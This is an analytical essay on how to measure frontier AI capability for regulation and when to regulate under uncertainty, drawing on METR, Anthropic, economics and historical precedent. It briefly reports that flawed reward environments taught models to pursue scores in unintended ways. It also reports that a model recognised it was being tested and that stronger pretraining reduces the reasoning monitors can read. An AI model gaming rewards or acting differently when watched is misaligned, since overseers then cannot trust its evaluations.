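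This is weak evidence that the models were safe, because so few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect on completion. Even if ten people with AI models had finished instead of four, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial does make a very large effect unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

By the time the results appeared, those models were no longer the strongest available. Anthropic reported the same problem with an extensive laboratory trial it supported, saying that more powerful models come out before such studies end. A regulator could reduce the delay by keeping a laboratory and a pool of volunteers ready and repeating the trial with each new generation of models. Each round would still take weeks or months, and the trial would protect people only if the stricter safeguards applied in the meantime.

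### From commitments to public goals

In version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the industry. A Frontier Safety Roadmap now sets out goals that, "rather than being hard commitments", are public targets against which Anthropic grades its own progress. Every three to six months, the company is to publish a Risk Report on what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what safeguards are in place. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

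Critics read the revision as proof that Anthropic kept its commitments while they were easy to keep and dropped them when they began to constrain it. The company's own explanation partly supports them. Besides the ambiguous tests, it cited an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of meeting the higher standards alone. It quoted the research organisation RAND's judgement that one of those standards, protection against theft by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. That is a fair defence of its candour, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a promise to pause is useful precisely when the required safeguards can't be achieved.

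The episode is weaker evidence about regulation, because Anthropic wrote the thresholds, judged whether its own models had passed them and could change the policy at any time. Its competitors had no obligation to stop if Anthropic did. A legislature could bind all the companies, but a regulator using the same tests would get the same unclear results.

Outside checks have so far been limited. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed part of the first Risk Report and noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research. It did not try to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz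 had agreed with the release of an earlier model under ASL-3 safeguards, but warned in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process for such decisions "is breaking down".

机器之心 reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to work on security and on making models behave as intended. The company did eventually hold back its own development, but its chief executive made that decision and could also reverse it.

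### Why capability is hard to put on a scale

A numerical limit needs a more precise measure than "could help a novice make a weapon". The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra puts this horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

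The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had capped models at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether Opus 4.6 complied. The interval was so wide because the model had solved nearly all the tasks in the set, so the test gave little information about how much more it could do.

Writing harder tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that METR would need 3,200 hours of specialists' time to rate 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two people attempting each one. That could easily cost more than $1 million. The sum is small compared with the cost of a frontier model, and a legislature could make developers pay it. Finding enough specialists and waiting for them to finish may be the greater obstacle.

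The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for this. The rate at which they double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model rated at 24 hours might then belong at ten hours or at 55. This is a minor problem for a forecaster who wants to know how fast AI is improving, but a serious one for a regulator enforcing a fixed limit.

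METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development "are getting harder to measure". METR used much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 still scored "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Such scores depend on expert opinion, and a developer facing a ban would contest them.

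A model's measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on real internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A limit of "24 hours" would therefore mean very little unless lawmakers also specified which tasks to use.

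Another approach is to combine many tests into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a formula that Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out:

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, *α* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. If *α* is 1, a model scores 27% when its capability is one unit below the test's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and 88% when its capability is two units above. Researchers estimate *C* from the scores of many models on many tests.

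Lewis points out that the shape of the curve is an assumption. Another shape might fit the scores just as well and change the distances between models, though their order would mostly stay the same. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds a similar distortion in METR's time-horizon measure across 228 tasks and 26 models. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

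A simple threshold can still work when the distance between scores has no clear meaning, because it only has to sort models into those above and those below. A safety margin is harder to set because it depends on that distance. A toxicologist who divides a dose by 100 knows what a hundredth of the dose is, but nobody knows whether ten points below a dangerous score is a wide margin or a narrow one.

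### Training loss

In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 90%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At 10%, the loss would be about 2.3. Pretraining loss is the average loss per token over a large amount of text that the model has not seen before, and a lower number means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of this average.

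Small changes in average loss can evidently accompany large changes in what a model can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (summarised in overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct token rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for the later model.

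Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone could be a successor to the current monitoring method, in which a second program reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

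This kind of limit is unusual because it marks how far experience extends, not a point where anyone thinks harm begins. Regulators can use it to slow the approach to a level of general ability not yet observed in any model, even without knowing what could go wrong there. Its weakness is that regulators can't tell from the loss what a model beyond the limit will be able to do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) records the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 might therefore come just before a dangerous change or well after one.

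Kaplan welcomed the proposal and replied with Anthropic's own figures, which 机器之心 reports along with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. But he argued that training loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most obvious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
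| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss also failed to track capability at Anthropic, where three successive Sonnet models scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 with the same loss of 0.279. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on loss would have missed nearly all the company's progress.

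Anthropic's recent models fit the proposal better. From Fable 5 to the internal model of November 2026, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the capability score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. Of the seven models in that range with both figures, only one breaks the pattern, an internal model from August that scored slightly below Opus 5.5 despite having a lower loss. Loss seems to track capability fairly well when pretraining drives progress and poorly when reinforcement learning does, and a legislator can't know in advance which will drive it.

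The next drawback is that developers could make their loss look worse without making their models worse, for example by changing how they finish pretraining or adding other training goals. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. A company could lower a capability score only by selling a worse product or deceiving its auditors. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model trained never to produce the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about whether subtler changes were cheating or ordinary research.

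Companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. A loss of 1.2 on a whole word is 1.2 per token if the word is one token and 0.6 if it is two. Auditors can fairly easily correct for this by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could readily assemble a shared set of test texts.

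Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety. If a law limits only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Among four Claude models that went through later training together, those with stronger pretraining also behaved better in Anthropic's automated audits. Their misaligned-behaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

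Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it should not carry much weight. It comes from only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could by itself have improved its score. Kaplan also concedes that stronger pretraining carries a danger, because it lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

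Larsen and colleagues share most of these worries and add that companies could keep discovering better methods while a limit was in force, then use them all at once when it ended. They still favour a limit on training loss, because it would delay new capabilities and give companies a working standard to improve. They would prefer one that also restricted research into more efficient training.

### Matching the measurement to the duty

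Even a poor proxy for danger can be good enough if the duty it triggers is light. Suppose a low threshold covers 30 models, three of them dangerous, and a higher one covers five, one of them dangerous. If developers must file a report that costs $100,000 for each model, the low threshold wastes $2.7 million on reports about 27 harmless models, but the regulator learns about all three dangerous ones. The higher threshold wastes only $400,000 but misses two dangerous models. If the duty is a ban, the low threshold takes 27 harmless models off the market. These figures are invented, but they suggest that reporting thresholds should be low and that legislators need much better evidence before using the same measurement to ban models.

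By this standard, SB 53's mistake was to combine fairly light duties with a high threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would add little burden, especially since the heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A legislature could also drop the operation count for those companies and cover every general-purpose model they train, so that better training methods would no longer exempt a model. That would add paperwork for some unremarkable models. A revenue test alone would also miss a small company with a very efficient method, so it makes sense to keep the operation count for all other companies.

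A rule that imposes stricter duties on more dangerous models needs a measurement that ranks models roughly by danger, that outsiders can check and that developers can't easily distort. Computing power is the easiest for outsiders to check, while capability comes closest to meeting the other two conditions. Combining measurements helps only if crossing any one limit is enough to trigger the duties. A rule that applied to models with a training loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145 would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3. If the rule had required both conditions, it would have covered neither model, and a developer could have escaped it by distorting whichever number was easier to change.

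Kaplan suggests tracking loss as an early warning, together with capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise gives AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring at least as much weight as the usual measures of performance. There is no agreed scale for AI's share of the work or for monitoring quality, so for now both are better suited to reports than to limits.

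The measurements also become available at different times. A company knows how much computing power it plans to use before training begins and knows the training loss by the end of pretraining, but it can measure capability properly only when the model is finished. A rule that applies at public release may come too late, because companies use new models internally first. In November 2026, Anthropic had not released its strongest model. Amodei has proposed that companies wait a number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, to leave time for testing. OpenAI has joined Anthropic in agreeing to admit outside evaluators. Legislators could make the waiting period compulsory without first deciding what test score is too high, though they would have to decide who can extend it when the results are unclear.

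## Acting early or waiting to learn

A compulsory waiting period gives testers time to learn about a new model, but it also delays any benefits from it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people can learn in that time and what they can still change afterwards. Economists began to analyse this kind of choice in the 1970s, for decisions about forests and motorways.

### Option value

A government that preserves a forest this year can still clear it for farming next year, but if it clears the forest now, it can't get it back. In the meantime, biologists may discover that the forest is much more valuable than anyone thought. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected value of the farmland with that of the forest, but it leaves out the government's ability to act on what biologists find if it waits. Economists call the value of that ability option value, or quasi-option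 value when they write about the environment.

Two papers introduced the idea in 1974. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* analysed the development of natural areas, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't dislike risk.

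But waiting is not always right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the original paper's caution that irreversibility only reduces the benefits of going ahead, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the uncertainty.

Supporters of AI regulation can apply the argument to publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible, like clearing the forest, because nobody can recall them. Critics can apply it to passing a law that no later legislature will manage to repeal.

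### A two-period example

Suppose that unrestricted use of a new technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, a period of unrestricted use also does irreversible harm of 100. The table shows the expected value of several policies. When the evidence arrives by the second period, people use the technology in that period only if it is safe, so the period has an expected value of 80% of 10, or 8.

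| Policy in the first period | How people learn the truth | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Research or use | 10 − 20 + 8 = −2 |
| Restrict, then follow the evidence | Research | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Restrict under a law nobody can repeal | Research | 0 |
| Restrict | Only use would reveal it | 0 |
| Allow a trial at one tenth of the scale | Only use would reveal it | 1 − 2 + 8 = 7 |

If the danger can be discovered only by using the technology, a government that restricts it learns nothing by the second period. Permitting it then would be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the government keeps the restriction and gets nothing. A small trial avoids this by giving up a little safety to learn about the danger.

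The size of the harm matters most. If research will reveal the truth anyway, the second period is the same whether the government permits or restricts in the first, so the choice depends only on whether the benefit of 10 exceeds the expected harm. At a 20% chance of danger, permitting is better when the harm is below 50. With a harm of 20, permitting yields 10 − 4 + 8 = 14, and restricting yields 8. Reversibility matters because it reduces the harm. If people could cheaply repair 80 of the 100 units of harm, the government should treat the harm as 20.

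Ease of repeal matters most for medium-sized harms. If the harm is 80, permitting yields 2. Restricting yields 8 if the legislature is certain to repeal the law once the technology proves safe, and 0 if it never will. Restricting is therefore better only if the chance of repeal is above 25%. Dickinson and Frazier's complaint that statutes are "sticky" is strong in such a case. It is weaker when the harm is 100, because even a permanent ban is then slightly better than permitting.

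The trial looks attractive because the example assumes that it always reveals the danger. Suppose it does so with probability *q*, and the government permits full use whenever the trial finds nothing. The expected value is then

−11 + 18*q*,

which is positive only if *q* is above about 61%. A trial with one million users would quickly show how often a model invents refund policies. But if only one user in ten million would use the model to attack a water system, the trial has about a 10% chance of including such a person. In that case the government learns too little to permit full use afterwards, and the trial loses 1 on average. The calculation also assumes that a tenth of the use does a tenth of the harm. That is reasonable for bad medical advice, but not for a model whose weights a single thief can copy.

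### When the law is hard to undo

Robert Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) weighs the irreversible harm that waiting can cause against the irreversible cost of acting. In one example, a government can pay $2 billion to stop a source of pollution that would otherwise do an expected $2.5 billion of damage. Under a conventional analysis, it should pay at once. But in ten years the government will learn whether each ton of pollution does 50% less damage than it now expects or 50% more. If it can't recover any of the $2 billion, waiting is better by $87 million.

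Pindyck then supposes that the government can recover 90% of the cost by reversing the policy after ten years. In that case, acting at once is better than waiting by $98 million. Acting at once becomes the better choice when the government can recover about three-quarters of the cost. It is also better if the pollution disappears more slowly, even when the government can recover none of the cost.

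Costs are recoverable in this sense if they are spread over time and stop when the policy stops. Most of the cost of an annual audit or an incident-reporting system is recoverable, because a company can stop paying soon after repeal. The losses from a ban on training are harder to recover, since researchers may leave and customers permanently lose the benefits of models that were never trained. Option value is therefore a reason for governments to introduce audits and reporting earlier than bans, which fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

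Pindyck finds that widening the range of possible damage without changing its average raises the advantage of waiting from $87 million to $506 million, even though the worst case is now worse. The government adopts the policy in the bad case whether or not it waits, and waiting saves it from wasting money in the good case. This reasoning holds for pollution that builds up gradually over ten years, but it fails if the worst case could arrive all at once during the wait, so the result would mislead a regulator worried about sudden catastrophe.

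### Why economists disagree about the pace of adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance of a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. Sectors that have switched then suffer damage, which is greater the more the technology has improved, and some can't switch back.

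People in this model learn by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming, however many sectors have switched. In the paper's illustration, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After *t* years without one, the probability is

*μ*(*t*) = 0.2*e*^(−0.05*t*) / (0.2*e*^(−0.05*t*) + 0.8).

It falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and that half the sectors that had switched would be unable to switch back.

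The best plan is to adopt the new technology slowly at first, then faster. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. By the paper's formula, no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years, and fewer than a third should have switched after 30. If the new technology instead improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

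A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces. Faster improvement makes a disaster more damaging. It also shifts more of the technology's total value into the distant future, so a short delay at the start loses relatively little of that value. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement justifies earlier adoption.

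These dates are not a reliable timetable for AI. In the model, the two technologies are equally good at the start, so society gives up almost nothing by delaying early on, whereas many people already find AI more useful than what it replaces. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider such estimates too unreliable for policy. The more robust finding is that companies will adopt the technology too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

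Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reaches a different conclusion by changing the assumption about how people learn of the harm. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" because, under it, people can discover the harm without anyone adopting the technology. In his own two-period model, people discover harm only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

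Suppose full use brings a benefit of 10 per period, with a 30% chance that it also does harm of 40 per period until people stop. The first period is worth 10 − 12 = −2 on average, so a government that expected to learn nothing would refuse. But a period of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful. That leaves a 70% chance of a safe benefit of 10 in the second period, worth 7, and brings the total to 5. More generally, if the benefit is *b*, the harm is *d* and people value both periods equally, full use is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below

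2*b* / (*d* + *b*).

In this example the limit is 40%. Without learning it would be *b*/*d*, or 25%.

Irreversibility complicates the result. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. An optimist in the table is someone who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| | People can reverse adoption | People cannot reverse adoption |
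|---|---|---|
| **Use reveals the harm** | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a mild pessimist |
| **Laboratory work reveals the harm** | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Acemoglu and Lensman's model belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, where learning never justifies speeding up. The two papers therefore differ mainly on the factual question of whether people can find out about the harms of AI without using it widely. Gans also makes two assumptions that strengthen the case for rapid adoption: that full use is certain to reveal any harm by the end of the first period, and that society can withstand the harm done in the meantime.

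### Where the information comes from

Environmental economists had already debated this. Fisher and Hanemann distinguished between "independent learning", which doesn't require development, and "dependent learning", which does. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning was often more relevant to environmental harm, and that even where some development was necessary, the important question was how much.

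Whether waiting helps with AI depends on the harm. Gans argues that researchers can't learn in a laboratory how students will change their habits over several years, or how a new social media algorithm will affect behaviour once everyone uses it. But the trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI models gave some information about biological weapons without anyone having to attempt one. Delay is more useful for dangers that can be tested this way, provided somebody pays for the research. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn simply as time passes, but regulators would learn very little from a six-month pause in which nobody ran any tests.

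Waiting is worth 8 in the two-period example only because people use the same technology in both periods. Evidence about a model that developers have since replaced may be worth much less, although regulators can reduce this problem by studying features that successive models share.

In the Hugging Face breach, testing OpenAI's agents both revealed the danger and caused the harm, so the case doesn't fit neatly into either category. Delaying public release would not have prevented the breach or kept people from learning from it. Banning the development of such agents could have prevented the breach, but it would have left people with less evidence about how agents fail.

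Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments, rather than full release, to identify harm while people can still limit it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, similarly propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a period of restricted experiments, and after any experiments decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They think taxes alone would work less well, because developers disagree about the risks and regulators can't observe what each developer expects.

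In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning both by use and by waiting. In their model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator about an irreversible technology, but it cares too little about the harm or gains too much from success. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how its interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case result by capping how far the company may scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives.

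The proof relies on the company's freedom to go more slowly than the cap. A company that would gain from going faster will hold back only if it sees value in waiting for more information, and society benefits from that caution at least as much as the company does. The regulator also has no reason at any stage to replace the cap with another policy, so companies don't have to trust a promise to keep it.

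This is probably the best theoretical case for regulating before the risks are well understood, but it assumes a regulator with unusual abilities. To set the cap, the regulator needs its own estimates of the probability of danger and of the gains and losses at each scale. It also needs a single measure of scale, which is hard to choose for frontier models. And it must be able to change the cap as soon as it learns something. A legislature that takes three years to amend a law can't do this, so it would have to give the power to an agency.

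### The precautionary principle

All these calculations use probabilities, and for some dangers nobody has a good estimate. Many governments then turn to the precautionary principle, but the phrase covers several rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The stronger Wingspread statement of 1998 calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established the causes, and places the burden of proof on the activity's proponents.

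The weak version rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay but doesn't otherwise determine what the government should do. A government following it could still permit the technology in the two-period example when the harm is 20, because restricting it would not be cost-effective. Under the strong version, the developer would have to show that the technology is safe. It couldn't do so given a 20% chance of danger, so the government would restrict the technology whether the harm was 100 or 20.

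Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle forbids every course, including doing nothing, because a restriction can be dangerous too. If a government holds back a model that is good at finding software flaws, hospitals may keep running software that criminals know how to break into. Anyone proposing the restriction would have to prove that this won't happen, and usually can't. Sunstein thinks people overlook the problem because they notice the losses a new technology might cause more readily than the benefits they would miss without it.

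A defender of the principle could answer that the burden falls only on whoever wants to do something new. That would make it usable again, but only by ignoring the people harmed by delay, and it is hard to see why their injuries should count for less.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) offer a better reply, which is to limit the principle to ruin, meaning irreversible harm on a global scale. Ordinary losses can average out over many decisions, but ruin is permanent, so repeated small risks of it add up. A society that takes a 1% risk of ruin 100 times has only about a 37% chance of surviving. Taleb and colleagues would forbid any activity that risks ruin unless scientists were nearly certain it was safe, and would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for other dangers.

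This removes most of the paralysis, because few policies threaten ruin. An invented refund policy clearly doesn't, while a permanent loss of control over advanced AI might. But people still have to agree on which dangers count as ruinous. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops and leave out nuclear energy, and many scientists would disagree at least about the crops. The precautionary principle also forbids every course again if someone argues plausibly that restricting AI increases another ruinous risk, such as a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop.

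The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed narrower conditions for precaution, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, maximin is too cautious. In the two-period example, following it means restricting the technology even when the harm is only 20, although permitting it is worth 14 on average. Gardiner would therefore use maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, face an unacceptable outcome under the other options, and consider only realistic threats.

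AI help with biological weapons arguably meets three of these conditions, since the outcome is unacceptable and realistic and its probability is unknown. The dispute is about the gains that caution would sacrifice. Someone who expects frontier models to cure major diseases within a few years cares far more about those gains than someone who expects slightly better office software. More evidence about AI's dangers won't settle this disagreement about its benefits.

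Maximin also requires a list of possible outcomes, so regulators can't apply it to failures nobody has thought of. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want radical efforts to keep governments' options open. Such efforts are easier to justify than a ban because trained staff and emergency powers may be useful against many failures. The most successful policy in the two-period example also requires both. A government gets the 8 from restricting a technology and then following the evidence only if it has people who can understand the evidence and the power to act on it.

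## Earlier technologies regulated before they were understood

Governments have often regulated new technologies on poor evidence, and have sometimes focused on the wrong danger. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser write in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried mainly that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser don't think this is a reason to wait, because officials can change a rule once they know better. Officials have revised rules quickly in some fields and very slowly in others.

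### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally turn a harmless microbe into one that caused epidemics or cancer. In July 1974 a group of American scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and laboratories around the world observed it. The following February, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume.

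Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference could name the dangers of recombinant DNA research but had almost no basis for estimating how likely they were. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) acknowledged that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect animals. It nevertheless sorted experiments into four levels of guessed risk and matched each to a level of containment. The lowest level required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating, and the highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. The scientists also postponed some experiments, including any that used more than ten litres of culture to make a potentially harmful product.

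The organisers set a cautious limit of ten litres only because large experiments seemed riskier than small ones. Nobody had found that harm began at that volume. They also recommended using bacteria that could barely multiply outside a laboratory. This could protect people even from harmful products nobody had thought of, but only if the bacteria really were that weak, so the organisers told scientists to test the bacteria rigorously.

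The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. At first the guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months they clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen.

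But NIH had not included a procedure for revising the guidelines, and they barely changed for two and a half years. The new version, which took effect in January 1979, let anyone see a proposed change 30 days before an advisory committee debated it in public. NIH then relaxed the rules quickly, and by July 1981 it had exempted research with K-12, the strain that scientists used in about 80% of studies. In 1982 the committee voted 17–3 to keep the remaining rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Congress had considered a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 and passed none, so officials could make these changes without new legislation.

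The strict early rules delayed some research. The highest-grade laboratories were scarce, and Time's *Doomsday* reported that two new ones were nearing completion. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to work at a British military laboratory. Its rivals at Genentech built the gene chemically and finished first. The guidelines restricted their method much less because of where the DNA came from, although the product was the same.

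Berg and Singer, two of the Asilomar organisers, wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists had since carried out millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and that most such work was no longer regulated. They credit guidelines that began strict and were relaxed as knowledge grew. The historian Susan Wright is more critical. According to Grist, she found transcripts in which scientists planning the safety experiments weighed how the results would look politically, and she says the weakened bacteria gave some test animals tumours. Two decades of safe use are much better evidence than those experiments, but officials didn't have that evidence when they relaxed the rules.

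### Nuclear power

The first reactor regulators also had no estimates of how likely accidents were, so they wrote rules that didn't require them. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes an approach based on "design basis accidents", conservative design and defence in depth. Regulators listed severe accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, and designers had to show that the plant would survive them. Designers also added generous safety margins and several barriers, in case one failed.

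This approach allowed companies to build reactors without knowing how often they would fail, but it depended on the list being complete. Later research revealed threats the early designers had not anticipated, according to E&E News' *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate*. Regulators responded by adding more equipment, and one regulator complained of piling "one safety system on the back of another".

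In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission asked the engineer Norman Rasmussen to estimate the probability of a serious nuclear accident. Earlier estimates had varied widely, and the American Nuclear Society quotes an official, Stephen Hanauer, as asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen's team used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures of individual parts and people. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. If a flood or a maintenance error also disables both once in 2,000 attempts, they fail together about six times as often. The method therefore depends on engineers identifying such shared causes.

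The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics objected that it understated its own uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, disavowed the executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The study had already identified small leaks and human error as larger contributors to risk than the large pipe break that the rules mainly addressed. The accident restored the study's reputation, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).

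The study was evidently better at identifying which failures mattered than at estimating the total risk. American power companies had run reactors for only a few hundred reactor-years by then. If the estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of one within 500 reactor-years was about 2.5%. A single accident can't prove the estimate wrong, but it gave regulators good reason not to rely on the number alone.

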